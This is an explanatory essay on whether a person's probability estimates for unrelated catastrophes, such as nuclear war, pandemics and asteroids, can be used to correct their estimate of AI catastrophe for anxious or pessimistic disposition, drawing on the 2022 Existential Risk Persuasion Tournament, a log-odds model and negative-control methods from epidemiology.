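# Using estimates for unrelated hazards to adjust AI catastrophe estimates for disposition

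## Why a person's other risk estimates are used to adjust the AI one

Researchers, professional forecasters and members of the public often estimate the chance that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe for humanity. The field calls this estimate p(doom), which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines as the subjective probability that AI will bring about an existentially catastrophic outcome. People who give a high number for AI often give high numbers for nuclear war and pandemics too. Some readers infer that such a person is gloomy or anxious by temperament. They propose using the person's estimates for other dangers to work out how much temperament raises the numbers, then subtracting that amount from the AI estimate.

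### Stated probabilities and the difficulty of scoring them

The probability a person states may differ from what they believe, and both may differ from the truth. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers, cites a 2023 finding about college graduates who estimated the size of existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked, and graduates who saw example odds for low-probability events gave much lower figures. A few examples are unlikely to have changed anyone's view of AI by that much, so most of the gap probably arises when people turn a vague belief into a number.

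People also use the word "doom" differently. Some mean extinction, while others include the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilization, and there is no standard method for estimating the probability. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of 89 people at a Harvard University event. Their median answer was in the 40–60% band before the event and the 60–80% band afterwards, although their average confidence in the first answer was only 2.72 on a scale from 1 to 5. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) estimated several catastrophic risks. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two exercises asked about different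 outcomes, and people who attend a talk on AI risk are presumably already worried, but the gap between the answers is still very large.

A reader could settle such a dispute about an ordinary forecast by waiting for the outcomes. If it rains on about 30% of the days that a forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain, the forecaster is doing well. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) explain that this doesn't work for AI catastrophe because nothing sufficiently like it has happened before. There is therefore no reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases from which to calculate a frequency. The outcome may also not be known for decades, and nobody would be left to check the forecasts after an extinction.

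A good record on other questions helps less than one might hope, as one of their thought experiments shows. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G knows the same probabilities but never reports anything below 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a probability of one in a hundred. F is the better forecaster. Yet if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing F ahead under the logarithmic score, which grades a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take on the order of a trillion. A person who inflates every small danger could therefore have a good record on elections and oil prices and still be wrong by a factor of ten thousand about catastrophes.

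Evidence since the XPT has not made it easier to choose whom to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) scored the 38 questions, out of 172, whose outcomes were known by then. Both superforecasters and domain experts had underestimated AI progress. On average, the superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the results that AI systems went on to achieve on four benchmarks, while the domain experts had given 24.6%. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all the scored questions, and participants' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk, so the more accurate forecasters held differing views on AI catastrophe.

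Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers. It has produced forecasts as good as those from traditional scoring in some practical settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies. But it offers little protection against a shared bias, since a forecaster who expects colleagues to be too pessimistic scores best by being equally pessimistic. Argument did not resolve the disagreement either. Few participants in the XPT changed their minds, despite payments for persuading others. Because the forecast is so hard to check, some readers consider the person who made it instead.

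### Heninger's general factor of doom

Jeffrey Heninger (2022) named this suspicion in *Against a General Factor of Doom*. He wrote the essay for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, but started from a survey of climate experts. The experts who expected severe damage from climate change and had little confidence in current efforts to limit it were more opposed to geoengineering (deliberate intervention to cool the planet) than their less pessimistic colleagues. Heninger had expected the reverse, since people who think the current plan is failing should be more willing to consider another. He guessed that each expert first decides how bad things are overall and then answers every specific question accordingly.

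He proposed a test in which people answer several questions that all bear on doom but have no obvious connection with each other. His climate examples were how much the Asian monsoon would weaken with one degree of warming, how many people a 50-centimetre rise in sea level would displace, how much carbon dioxide the United States will emit in 2040, and how plants would grow if particles in the stratosphere scattered 2% of incoming sunlight. Someone with a detailed picture of the climate has no particular reason to be gloomy about all four. If the answers rise and fall together across many people, a single overall verdict is probably shaping them.

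Heninger then drew up nine questions of this kind about AI, from how soon someone will develop artificial general intelligence to how hard it would be to enforce rules on research. He had a "vague impression" that many people's answers were correlated, but wrote, "I don't have any good evidence for this." He had looked at some random pairs of questions from a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, and the answers did not look correlated, but he had AI safety researchers in mind, a different group. He also had a graph that seemed to show a correlation between the answers to two questions, but its maker had described it as full of errors.

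Even the climate finding may have a simpler explanation. Lao Mein, a commenter on the essay, pointed out that the survey measured opposition to geoengineering, which a person can oppose without thinking it would fail. A climate scientist might fear that governments would use geoengineering as an excuse to keep burning coal. Those who expect the worst would fear this most, which could explain the finding without a general factor of doom.

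The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made the more important reply, also in the comments under Heninger's essay. He wrote that timelines (how soon advanced AI arrives), takeoff speed (how quickly it then improves) and p(doom) "really should be heavily correlated", and he was surprised that people's views on them were not more so. If advanced AI comes soon and improves fast, the world has less time to prepare, react, and find and fix mistakes, so a person who believes in short timelines and a fast takeoff should for that reason alone give a higher probability of catastrophe. A commenter called leogao similarly said that his own answers to most of the questions were correlated because they came from one underlying model of the problem.

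In the same discussion, Richard Korzekwa looked for beliefs that this defence does not cover. The view that advanced AI may arrive suddenly and by default explains pessimism about timelines, takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe at the first attempt. It does much less to explain why the same people also tend to be sure that the price of computing power will keep falling on trend, or that a frightening but limited AI accident would change nobody's behaviour. Kokotajlo broadly agreed that these two beliefs should be only mildly correlated with the rest, and that someone should measure the actual correlation.

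The dispute was therefore about which correlations a sensible set of beliefs would produce by itself. Short timelines can be linked to AI catastrophe in two or three steps of reasoning. It is much harder to link AI to supervolcanoes, so when a person is unusually gloomy about both, there is more reason to suspect that disposition is affecting their estimates. Heninger ended by saying that it would be interesting to see whether doominess in one field goes with doominess in others, which can be checked in the XPT data because the same people answered questions about several catastrophes. He did not suggest subtracting anything from anyone's estimate, which is what the correction does.

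### Disposition

Disposition here means a lasting tendency, such as trait anxiety or general pessimism, that raises or lowers a person's risk estimates for any danger, whatever the evidence. Trait anxiety is how anxious a person usually is, as opposed to state anxiety, which is how anxious they feel at the moment.

Psychologists have good evidence that some people are generally more pessimistic about risk than others. In *Trait Anxiety and Pessimistic Appraisal of Risk and Chance*, Stöber (1997) gave students in Berlin short first-person stories with gaps to fill, each with the most plausible of four phrases. In one story, somebody damages the narrator's bicycle while trying to steal it, and the student chooses how bad the damage was and how often this has happened before. Stöber also played music to make some of the students anxious. In both of his studies, trait anxiety was associated with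 more pessimistic appraisals of how likely events were and how much they mattered, for happy events as well as misfortunes. The induced mood, depression and the wish to make a good impression made no difference. Earlier experiments gave less consistent results, and in one of them a temporary bad mood raised people's estimates across the board. Still, *Attentional Control and Estimation of the Probability of Positive and Negative Events* reports that the tendency to think bad events likelier than good ones correlates reliably with trait anxiety in both children and adults.

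These studies, though, are about bicycles and examinations, and about things that might happen to the person answering. They make it plausible that disposition also affects estimates of nuclear war, but they don't show how much.

Sjoberg (1996), in *Signed-up members of the at-risk register*, explained a person's perception of the risk from nuclear waste by their attitude to nuclear power, a specific fear of radiation, and what he called general risk sensitivity. He measured general risk sensitivity as the person's average rating of several risks unrelated to radiation, and remarked that some people worry about virtually all risks and others about almost none. In the terms of the AI debate, these unrelated risks were control hazards, meaning dangers other than the one at issue that the same person also rates to provide a measure of disposition.

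### A simple model on the log-odds scale

Adjusting for disposition in percentage points can give impossible results. If disposition added ten percentage points to every estimate, removing it from a stated probability of 2% would leave −8%. Log-odds avoid this problem because any adjusted value converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. The odds of an event are p/(1−p), the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 20%, for example, has odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 and log-odds of ln(0.25) = −1.39. Converting back involves raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power −1.39, which gives odds of 0.25, and dividing by one plus the odds, which gives 0.25/1.25 = 0.20. An even chance has log-odds of zero, and anything less likely has negative log-odds. Adding a given amount to the log-odds always multiplies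 the odds by the same factor, so adding 2.30 makes the odds ten times as large whatever the starting probability.

On this scale the simplest model of a person's answer is a sum:

*log-odds for a hazard = group's level for that hazard + person's disposition + person's specific reasons + noise*

or, in symbols, **L = G + D + S + e**.

G is the group's typical answer, and it differs between hazards because people agree that some catastrophes are likelier than others. D varies from person to person but is the same for every hazard. S reflects what the person knows or believes about this hazard in particular, such as a conviction that nobody will learn to control advanced AI. The noise term e covers rounding, tiredness and a person's own interpretation of the word "catastrophe". If the wording of a question lowers everyone's answers equally, that effect is part of G.

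The correction tries to estimate D from the person's answers about hazards other than AI. For each of these control hazards, subtracting the group's level from the person's log-odds leaves D + S + e. Averaging over several control hazards tends to cancel the noise, e, and also the specific reasons, S, provided that those reasons are unrelated from one hazard to the next. The average is then roughly D, and subtracting it from the person's AI answer leaves the group's level, the person's reasons about AI, and noise. But a reason that applies to all the control hazards does not cancel, so it ends up in the estimate of D and the correction removes it as if it were disposition.

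Under this model, the correction also cannot remove some biases. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that within the AI safety community a high p(doom) has become a way to signal commitment to the cause. If so, signaling raises people's AI estimates but not their asteroid estimates, so it belongs in S, and adding more control hazards will not detect it. Sjoberg found a difference of this form, though not necessarily a bias, between Swedish experts on nuclear waste and the public. The experts rated nuclear waste as much less risky than the public did but rated non-nuclear risks about the same, so the difference was specific to the waste and did not come from their general sensitivity to risk.

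### Ana, Ben and Cal

In this example, three fictional forecasters each state the probability that each kind of catastrophe will happen by 2100. The log-odds are in brackets.

| | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemic | Natural disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% (−1.39) | 10% (−2.20) | 10% (−2.20) | 1% (−4.60) |
| Ben | 20% (−1.39) | 1% (−4.60) | 1% (−4.60) | 0.1% (−6.91) |
| Cal | 2% (−3.89) | 1% (−4.60) | 1% (−4.60) | 0.1% (−6.91) |

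Ana and Cal differ by about a factor of ten on everything. The gaps between them look unequal in percentage points (18, 9, 9 and 0.9), but in log-odds they are about 2.5, 2.4, 2.4 and 2.3. Subtracting one person's answer from another's cancels the group's level, so the model predicts a nearly constant gap between two people who have similar reasons and different dispositions. Ben and Cal agree on everything except AI, where Ben is higher by 2.5 in log-odds, so the difference between them comes from something specific to AI.

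Ana and Ben both gave 20% for AI, so a reader who saw only the AI column would treat them alike. A reader who corrects for disposition, with Cal as the baseline, would lower Ana's estimate a good deal and leave Ben's unchanged.

Whether this adjustment is right for Ana depends on facts about her that are not in the table. If she is an anxious person, she would also give high figures for dam failures and plane crashes, and being calmer would lower all her estimates, including the one for AI, without her learning anything new about the hazards. Her D is then about 2.4 above Cal's because of her anxiety, and removing that difference is reasonable.

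Suppose instead that Ana is calm and has spent years reading about how governments deal with large dangers. She has concluded that they mishandle all of them by ignoring warnings, skimping on precautions and responding late. This is a fragility view, the sincere and reasoned belief that civilization handles large dangers badly. It raises her estimates for AI, nuclear war and pandemics. It also raises her estimate for natural disasters, since whether an eruption becomes a catastrophe depends partly on food reserves and on governments that can distribute them. Real beliefs can also be this broad. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* (2026) describes a study in which people who thought that the end was near and that humans were causing it perceived greater risk from global threats. In the model, Ana's belief is a specific reason that applies to all four hazards, and the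 correction would remove it from her AI estimate although it is as relevant to AI as to the others.

Both accounts of Ana lead to the same four numbers. To choose between them, a reader would need other evidence, such as her score on an anxiety questionnaire or a sign that she lowers her estimates when a government handles a danger well.

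## How far estimates for different catastrophes rise and fall together

Using Ana's estimates for nuclear war and pandemics to correct her AI estimate makes sense only if people who give high figures for one kind of catastrophe usually give high figures for others. The XPT is a good place to check this, because every participant worked from the same detailed definitions.

### The tournament of 2022

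The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, whom the Forecasting Research Institute counted as 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with one of the organizers, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Karger said the team wrote to universities, companies and think tanks, about 500 people applied, and research assistants judged who counted as an expert. The team took more experts on AI than on climate change because it had more questions about AI, and it found only about ten nuclear experts. Karger called the result a convenience sample.

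Every participant estimated the chance that AI, nuclear war and other sources would cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, or human extinction, by several dates up to 2100. Participants also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much money the largest AI training run would cost. They first forecast alone, then revised their answers in teams of similar people, then in teams that mixed superforecasters with experts, and finally after seeing what other teams had said. The organizers worried about spreading dangerous information, so they kept catastrophic and extinction risks from pathogens out of the main tournament and asked about them in a separate survey at the beginning and end. As a result, participants debated those answers less than the ones on AI and nuclear war.

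The XPT's organizers could easily pay people for accuracy on the short-run questions, and they set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030. For the long-run questions they used reciprocal scoring, paying participants to predict what superforecasters and domain experts would say, and asked for people's own estimates without paying for accuracy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* for adding measures of this kind where outcomes arrive too slowly to grade anyone. Karger said that in an experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people paid under either kind of scoring did better on short-run questions than people who weren't. The organizers' report relies mainly on the unpaid long-run estimates, so disposition had more room to affect them than in an ordinary forecasting contest.

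The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that "predictions about risk were highly correlated across topics". Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also gave higher ones, on average, for biological risks and the use of nuclear weapons. The announcement gives no correlation coefficient, so it doesn't show how much to adjust an estimate. It also reports that the participants who were best at predicting other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

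In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not especially extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried other people were about AI in the long run. Karger and colleagues think participants may have looked more freely for evidence that confirmed their views when the risk of embarrassing feedback was lower. Disposition could likewise have the most influence on answers that nobody will ever check. But many of the short-range questions were about matters like computing costs, where it isn't obvious which answer a gloomy person would give.

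### From a correlation to a shared component

In the simple model, where a person's log-odds are the sum of the group's level, disposition (D), specific reasons (S) and noise (e), a correlation has a direct meaning. Suppose that people's reasons for worrying about AI are unrelated to their reasons for worrying about nuclear war, and that answers about the two hazards vary from person to person by the same amount. The correlation between the two sets of log-odds is then

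**r = Var(D) / [Var(D) + Var(S) + Var(e)]**

Var stands for variance, which measures how much a quantity differs between people. A correlation of 0.5 would mean that disposition accounts for half of the variance in each answer.

The size of the correction also depends on how widely forecasters' answers vary. The table below assumes that the log-odds for AI catastrophe have a standard deviation of 2, a number invented for illustration. The forecaster in the table puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and has a disposition one standard deviation above the group's average.

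| Correlation between hazards | Standard deviation of D | Factor by which D multiplies this person's odds | 20% after removing D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 2.4 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 4.1 | 6% |
| 0.8 | 1.79 | 6.0 | 4% |

Even a weak correlation would cut this person's estimate by more than half. But the table is calculated as if the whole shared component were disposition. If people also have reasons that apply to several hazards, those reasons raise the correlation, r, too, so r is an upper limit on disposition's share of the variance.

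Calculating r from the XPT requires first deciding how to handle answers of zero, which have no log-odds. Between five and ten of the roughly 160 answers to each of the main extinction questions were exactly zero, and most of these came from superforecasters. Leaving them out removes some of the most optimistic people, while replacing them with a tiny number can give a few people a lot of influence over the result. Correlating ranks avoids the problem, but a rank correlation does not give an amount of log-odds to subtract.

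The experts' median estimates of extinction from AI and from nuclear war were about seven or eight times the superforecasters'. Pooling two groups that differ like this produces a positive correlation between the AI and nuclear estimates, even if the two are unrelated among the experts alone. The correlation within each group would be more informative about individual disposition.

Karger told Rodriguez that he had wondered beforehand whether the experts would be more worried about everything. But the two groups gave virtually identical estimates for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids. That counts against a general gloominess among the experts, though perhaps only weakly, because forecasters can base asteroid estimates on a long record of impacts, which leaves little room for gloominess to affect them.

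Karger also said that experts in a given field had "very correlated beliefs" compared with experts in other fields. So what looks like a personal tendency may partly come from a profession or community, since people who read the same books and go to the same meetings can come to share high estimates for several hazards even if their temperaments differ. According to a commenter on the institute's announcement, the full report found that about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which prioritizes reducing risks from AI and pandemics.

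### Bad moods and unrelated dangers

A survey can't separate temperament from these other influences, but an experiment can change how people feel without changing their information about the hazards. Johnson and Tversky (1983) had some people read a short newspaper story about a tragic event, such as a fatal stabbing, and then estimate how common various risks and other unwelcome events are.

Johnson and Tversky found that a story about a stabbing raised estimates for natural hazards as much as for homicide. If the story had worked by reminding people of a particular danger, estimates for homicide should have risen most, with smaller increases for similar dangers and little or none for floods. A happy story lowered estimates for all the hazards by a comparable amount. A third experiment added questions about topics unrelated to death, such as bankruptcy and divorce, and the stories again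 affected answers on every topic.

This is the best reason to think that something other than evidence can raise a person's estimates for many hazards at once. The participants had learned about one stabbing and nothing about floods, so they had no good reason to raise their flood estimates. In the model's terms, the sad story increased everyone's D.

The experiment doesn't test lasting temperament, though. A mood from a newspaper story presumably fades within hours, while the proposed correction concerns how a person answers year after year. Mood can still create a correlation in a questionnaire that people complete in one sitting, because someone who has had a terrible morning may raise every estimate. It is a less likely explanation for correlations in the XPT's main questions, which participants returned to over four months. Participants in the experiment also estimated how often familiar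 things happen, and a forecaster who has spent weeks on nuclear strategy may be harder to influence than a student guessing the number of house fires.

Later findings are mixed. In one field study, researchers prompted students on their mobile phones at thirty random moments of the working day to report their mood and assess a risk. Mood explained a significant part of the variation in their assessments. When the students reassessed six of the risks afterwards, they rated them lower than they had at the time. Stöber, however, found an effect of trait anxiety but none of induced mood. This fits the idea of a lasting disposition better than Johnson and Tversky's result does.

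### Beliefs and habits that look like disposition

Rodriguez criticised the XPT correlations to Karger, saying they might mean that the forecasts mostly reflect how optimistic people are. Karger replied that the correlations were one of his favourite findings. He said people may differ over how resilient the world is, and he thought it "impossible to differentiate" that from some people being far too pessimistic and others far too optimistic. He gave the example of whether the world came close to nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. Someone who thinks it did has a reason to expect trouble with AI as well.

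One commenter on the institute's announcement suggested giving every participant a personality test. The commenter guessed that the people most worried about AI would score higher on neuroticism, a tendency toward anxiety and other negative feelings, because neurotic people probably see the world as more dangerous in general. These scores would help a reader choose between the two accounts of Ana.

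Karger's account of a later project gives some reason to doubt that temperament explains most of the disagreement about AI. The institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were worried about it for about eight weeks of discussion. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1% and the median worried participant at 25%, a gap of 5.8 in log-odds. Asked about the next 1,000 years and a broader set of bad outcomes, the sceptics said 30% and the worried group 40%, a gap of only 0.4. If one group were just gloomier, its answers should have stayed well above the other's on both questions. Most of the difference seems to have been about timing, and the sceptics did tend to argue from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. However, the two questions covered different outcomes, and the institute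 picked these people for their disagreement about AI, so they aren't typical forecasters.

People's habits with numbers can also raise or lower all their estimates together. Karger mentioned an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about AI causing human extinction and then put the chance at about 15%. Another optimist might say one in a million. If each of them uses numbers the same way when asked about pandemics, Khan will seem gloomier about everything, even though both are optimists.

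The gap of almost a million between college graduates' answers about AI comes from a survey of the public that ran alongside the XPT. After people saw a list of rare events with their probabilities, their median for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 2% to one in 30 million, and their median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to one in 15 million. These are falls of 13.3 and 13.6 in log-odds. The two should move together to some extent, because AI is one of the causes in the second question. Even so, the shift is almost exactly what the model would count as a change in disposition, although a list of probabilities produced it. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, and several people just picked the lowest number still on it. They seem to have meant little more than "very unlikely".

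An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected experts and superforecasters to be less susceptible, because most of the experts had already thought the questions through and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Another commenter agreed but pointed out that even a much smaller effect could change the estimates enormously.

*Subjective probability is modulated by emotions* describes how feelings can affect the habit of avoiding extreme probabilities. People who felt more in control, which psychologists call emotional dominance, gave more similar probabilities to likely and unlikely combinations of events. In a second study, the researchers had people write about their own experiences to make them feel more or less in control, and the results suggested that the feeling itself changes the habit. Avoiding very small numbers inflates every estimate for a rare catastrophe,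 yet the people who did it most were those who felt in control, which is not typical of anxiety.

A correction based on control hazards can remove the effect of a forecaster's habit in reporting numbers as well as that of temperament, but only if the habit raises every answer by the same amount in log-odds. Suppose that Narayanan and Kapoor's Forecaster G, who never reports less than 1%, believes that AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and an asteroid has a one-in-a-million chance. G reports 20% and 1%. The habit has raised the asteroid answer by 9.2 in log-odds and left the AI answer unchanged, so a reader who used asteroids as the control hazard would lower the AI estimate to correct for a habit that had not affected it.

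## Which hazards can serve as control questions

Asteroids were a bad control for Forecaster G. Epidemiologists also have to choose controls when they study a treatment without a randomized trial, and they have developed criteria for good ones.

### Negative controls in epidemiology

A negative control is a comparison that should show no effect unless something is wrong with the study. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularized the term in epidemiology in 2010, taking the idea from laboratory scientists, who often repeat an experiment without its key ingredient. A negative control outcome is one that researchers examine in place of the outcome they care about. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) restates Lipsitch and colleagues' two conditions for such an outcome. The treatment must have no causal effect on it, and whatever biases the main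 comparison must bias this one too.

For example, many studies had found that older people who got the flu vaccine were much less likely to die during the flu season than those who didn't. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) compared deaths in the two groups before, during and after the season among 72,527 people aged 65 and over. Vaccinated people had 0.39 times the risk of death of unvaccinated people before the season, 0.56 times during it and 0.74 times after it. The difference was largest before the season, when there was little flu for the vaccine to prevent, so healthier people were probably more likely to get vaccinated. The researchers concluded that this bias was large enough to explain the whole apparent benefit during the season.

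A bias like this is harder to remove than to detect. Dividing 0.56 by 0.39 gives 1.44, which would imply that the vaccine raised the risk of death by 44%. Dividing 0.56 by 0.74 gives 0.76, which would imply that it lowered the risk by about a quarter. The healthier group's advantage seems to have faded over the months, so the corrected result depends on which period the researcher uses as the control.

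For AI estimates, the bias is disposition and the control outcome is the person's estimate for another hazard. Disposition should affect both estimates about equally. The control hazard should also have no causal link to AI or to the person's reasons for worrying about AI.

Bots and colleagues point out that nobody can verify that two questions share a bias, so researchers have to argue for it. In a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, only 4.3% (about eight papers) explained why the control should share the bias, and 43.5% did not specify what type of bias they were trying to address. *Negative controls*, a paper on the method's caveats, explains that a control can also mislead, because measurement error can make it look biased when the main result is sound, and two opposing biases can cancel and make it look unbiased. For example, a person who misreads the nuclear question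 may look gloomy even if their AI estimate is sound.

### Comparing the candidates

Asteroid risk has almost no link to AI, but forecasters can base their estimates on a long record of impacts, so disposition affects their answers only weakly. Such a question is said to have a low loading. Suppose that anxiety raised Ana's AI answer by 2.4 in log-odds but her asteroid answer by only 0.5, because she had read about impact rates. Subtracting 0.5 from the log-odds of her AI estimate would lower it from 20% to 13%, while removing the full effect would lower it to about 2%.

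Estimates of natural extinction risk are also tiny. The median superforecaster in the XPT put the chance at about 0.004% by 2100. Few people have a feel for the difference between one in 20,000 and one in 200,000, so answers in this range probably depend a lot on how people round. Disposition can affect supervolcano estimates more than asteroid estimates, but so can beliefs about how fragile the world is.

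Natural pandemics are an intermediate case. There have been many, but hardly any killed a tenth of humanity, so a forecaster has some data and still has to guess. AI matters less here than for engineered pandemics, though someone who expects AI to speed up vaccine development might give a lower estimate.

Estimates of the risk of nuclear war depend heavily on judgement, since countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war and people disagree about how close the Cold War came to nuclear war. But a person's views about AI may be one reason their estimate is high, for instance if they think AI will push commanders into faster decisions. This link is stronger for engineered pandemics, since some people fear them mainly because AI could help somebody design a pathogen.

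The adjusted AI estimate can depend heavily on whether nuclear war or engineered pandemics is the control. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement compared the superforecasters' estimates with those of the philosopher Toby Ord in *The Precipice*. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over about a century at 0.1% for nuclear war, one in 30 for engineered pandemics and one in ten for AI. The median superforecaster's estimates for extinction by 2100 were 0.074%, 0.01% and 0.38%, respectively. With superforecasters as the baseline and nuclear war as the control, Ord is only slightly more pessimistic, and his AI estimate falls from 10% to 7.6%. With engineered pandemics as the control, it falls to 0.03%. Averaging the two corrections in log-odds gives 0.5%, which is far from both results.

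Part of this gap arises because Ord's figures include outcomes short of extinction. Still, disposition alone is unlikely to explain why he is about as worried as others about nuclear war but several hundred times more worried about pathogens. He presumably has specific reasons for his view of pathogens, and a reader who used pathogens as the only control question would mistake the effect of those reasons for disposition.

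Climate change poses a different problem because people's answers often follow their politics. An optimist on the left may give a higher figure than a pessimist on the right, and AI catastrophe does not divide people along the same line. Subtracting a climate answer could therefore add a political bias to the AI estimate. News coverage may also affect people's answers. One commenter on the announcement had expected man-made climate change to rank first among the extinction risks because people hear so much about it.

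Personal risks such as accidents and illness have very little to do with AI, and Stöber's evidence about trait anxiety concerns everyday misfortunes like these. But people's real risks differ, so a motorcyclist who expects a serious accident may be calm and well informed. A researcher could instead ask about an average person of the same age, but that risk is available in official statistics, so disposition would again have less influence on the estimates. It is also unclear how well worry about one's own health predicts pessimism about wars between states.

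The hazards best separated from AI tend to be those with a known rate or a personal element, while uncertain, worldwide hazards tend to share causes with AI. A mixture is probably best, because Ana would give high estimates for illness as well as nuclear war if she were anxious, but only for dangers that governments have to manage if she had a fragility view. Bots and colleagues mention a suggestion to rank the controls in advance by how well they meet the assumptions. The ranking gives the researcher some guidance when the controls give different results, and makes it harder to choose whichever one gives the preferred answer.

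### Anchoring vignettes

Another approach is to have everyone judge the same made-up case. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) developed it in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* because people use the same answer scale differently. They quote the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people in Kerala live longer than people elsewhere in India but report far more illness, while people in Bihar live short lives and report little. Judged by these reports alone, Bihar would seem healthier than Kerala.

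To measure political influence, King and colleagues asked people how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, on a five-point scale from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". People then rated several fictional characters on the same scale. Alison lacks clean drinking water, but she and her neighbours support a candidate who has promised to fix this and will probably win. Moses also lacks clean water, but he can't vote and thinks nobody in government cares. Each character has the same amount of say whoever rates them, so differences between people's ratings of the same character show how they use the scale differently. Someone who gives both Moses and themselves "some say" is reporting as little influence as Moses has.

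*Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, describes a test of it using eyesight. Slovakians did better than Chinese participants on an eye chart, but the Chinese participants rated their own sight higher. After the vignette correction, the self-ratings put the two countries in the same order as the eye chart.

The guide treats a person's rating of themselves as the true level plus an effect of how they use the scale, so subtracting that effect, as measured by the vignettes, leaves the true level. If the person uses the scale differently for the vignettes and for themselves, the difference remains as an error. The correction still helps as long as this error is smaller than the original bias. For example, if disposition raises an AI answer by 2.4 in log-odds, a control question will reduce the error if disposition raises its answer by between 0 and 4.8, though only slightly near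 either end. This calculation ignores the person's specific reasons, which can make the correction worse.

The idea could carry over to probabilities with a vignette like this one. Two neighbouring countries have moved troops to their border six times in fifty years, and fighting followed twice. They have now moved troops there again, and mediators have arrived. How likely is fighting within a year? Everyone has the same facts, so knowledge of real wars and opinions about AI should matter much less than in a question about nuclear war. If the group's typical answer is 30% and Ana's is 60%, her answer is 1.25 higher in log-odds. Subtracting that difference from the log-odds of her AI catastrophe estimate would lower it from 20% to 7%.

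King and colleagues' main assumption, response consistency, is that a person uses the scale in the same way for the vignette and the real question. This is more doubtful for probabilities of catastrophe. Forecaster G, for example, is accurate about a border dispute at 30% but wildly wrong about anything below 1%. The guide recommends spacing the vignettes evenly across the range of people's real answers. For AI catastrophe, they would need to cover probabilities from perhaps one in 10,000 up to 30%, and it is hard to write a short story in which the evidence points to one in 10,000.

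King and colleagues also assume that everyone understands each vignette the same way. A person who believes governments mishandle every danger may give the mediators less credit, so a fragility view could affect this answer too, though probably less than it affects a question about the fate of civilization.

### Wording the questions

The control and AI questions should concern equally severe outcomes. In the XPT, the median superforecaster thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction by 2100. But for a catastrophe that kills 10% of the population, the median was higher for nuclear war (4%) than for AI (2.13%). Comparing extinction from AI with a nuclear catastrophe would therefore measure the difference in severity as well as the difference between the hazards.

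The control questions should also have the same deadline as the AI question. In Karger's later project, the AI sceptics and the worried participants gave very different estimates for 2100 but similar ones for the next thousand years. If the deadlines differed, researchers could mistake a view about the pace of change for general pessimism.

Hazard definitions should not overlap. If somebody uses an AI system to design a virus that kills billions, a forecaster could count it under AI, engineered pandemics or both. Counting it under both makes the two estimates more similar for a reason unrelated to disposition. The XPT avoided one such overlap by excluding natural pathogens from its question on natural extinction. Separate definitions don't remove the causal link between hazards, so a forecaster who expects AI to make engineered pandemics more likely may still give a high estimate for them.

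The answer format probably matters most. In the XPT's public survey, the median estimate for extinction fell by almost six orders of magnitude when people saw a list of example probabilities, but these people also gave odds ("1 in X") instead of percentages. A commenter on the announcement thought the odds format was responsible, because people meet percentages in contexts like elections and odds in contexts like lotteries. Another commenter expected the examples to matter more and suggested separating the two effects by showing one group rare events in percentages and another group common events in odds. In the follow-up, people chose the lowest number left on the list, which favours the examples as the explanation but doesn't rule out an effect of the odds format. The institute's employee said the team had not spent much time on this effect beforehand and was surprised by its size.

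Even a tenth of the fall in the public's AI estimate would be 1.3 in log-odds, more than half the gap between Ana and Cal. A reader who takes someone's AI figure from a podcast and their nuclear figure from a survey may therefore mostly be measuring the difference in question format. All the questions should offer the same scale and the same examples, if any, and answers of zero should be handled the same way for each.

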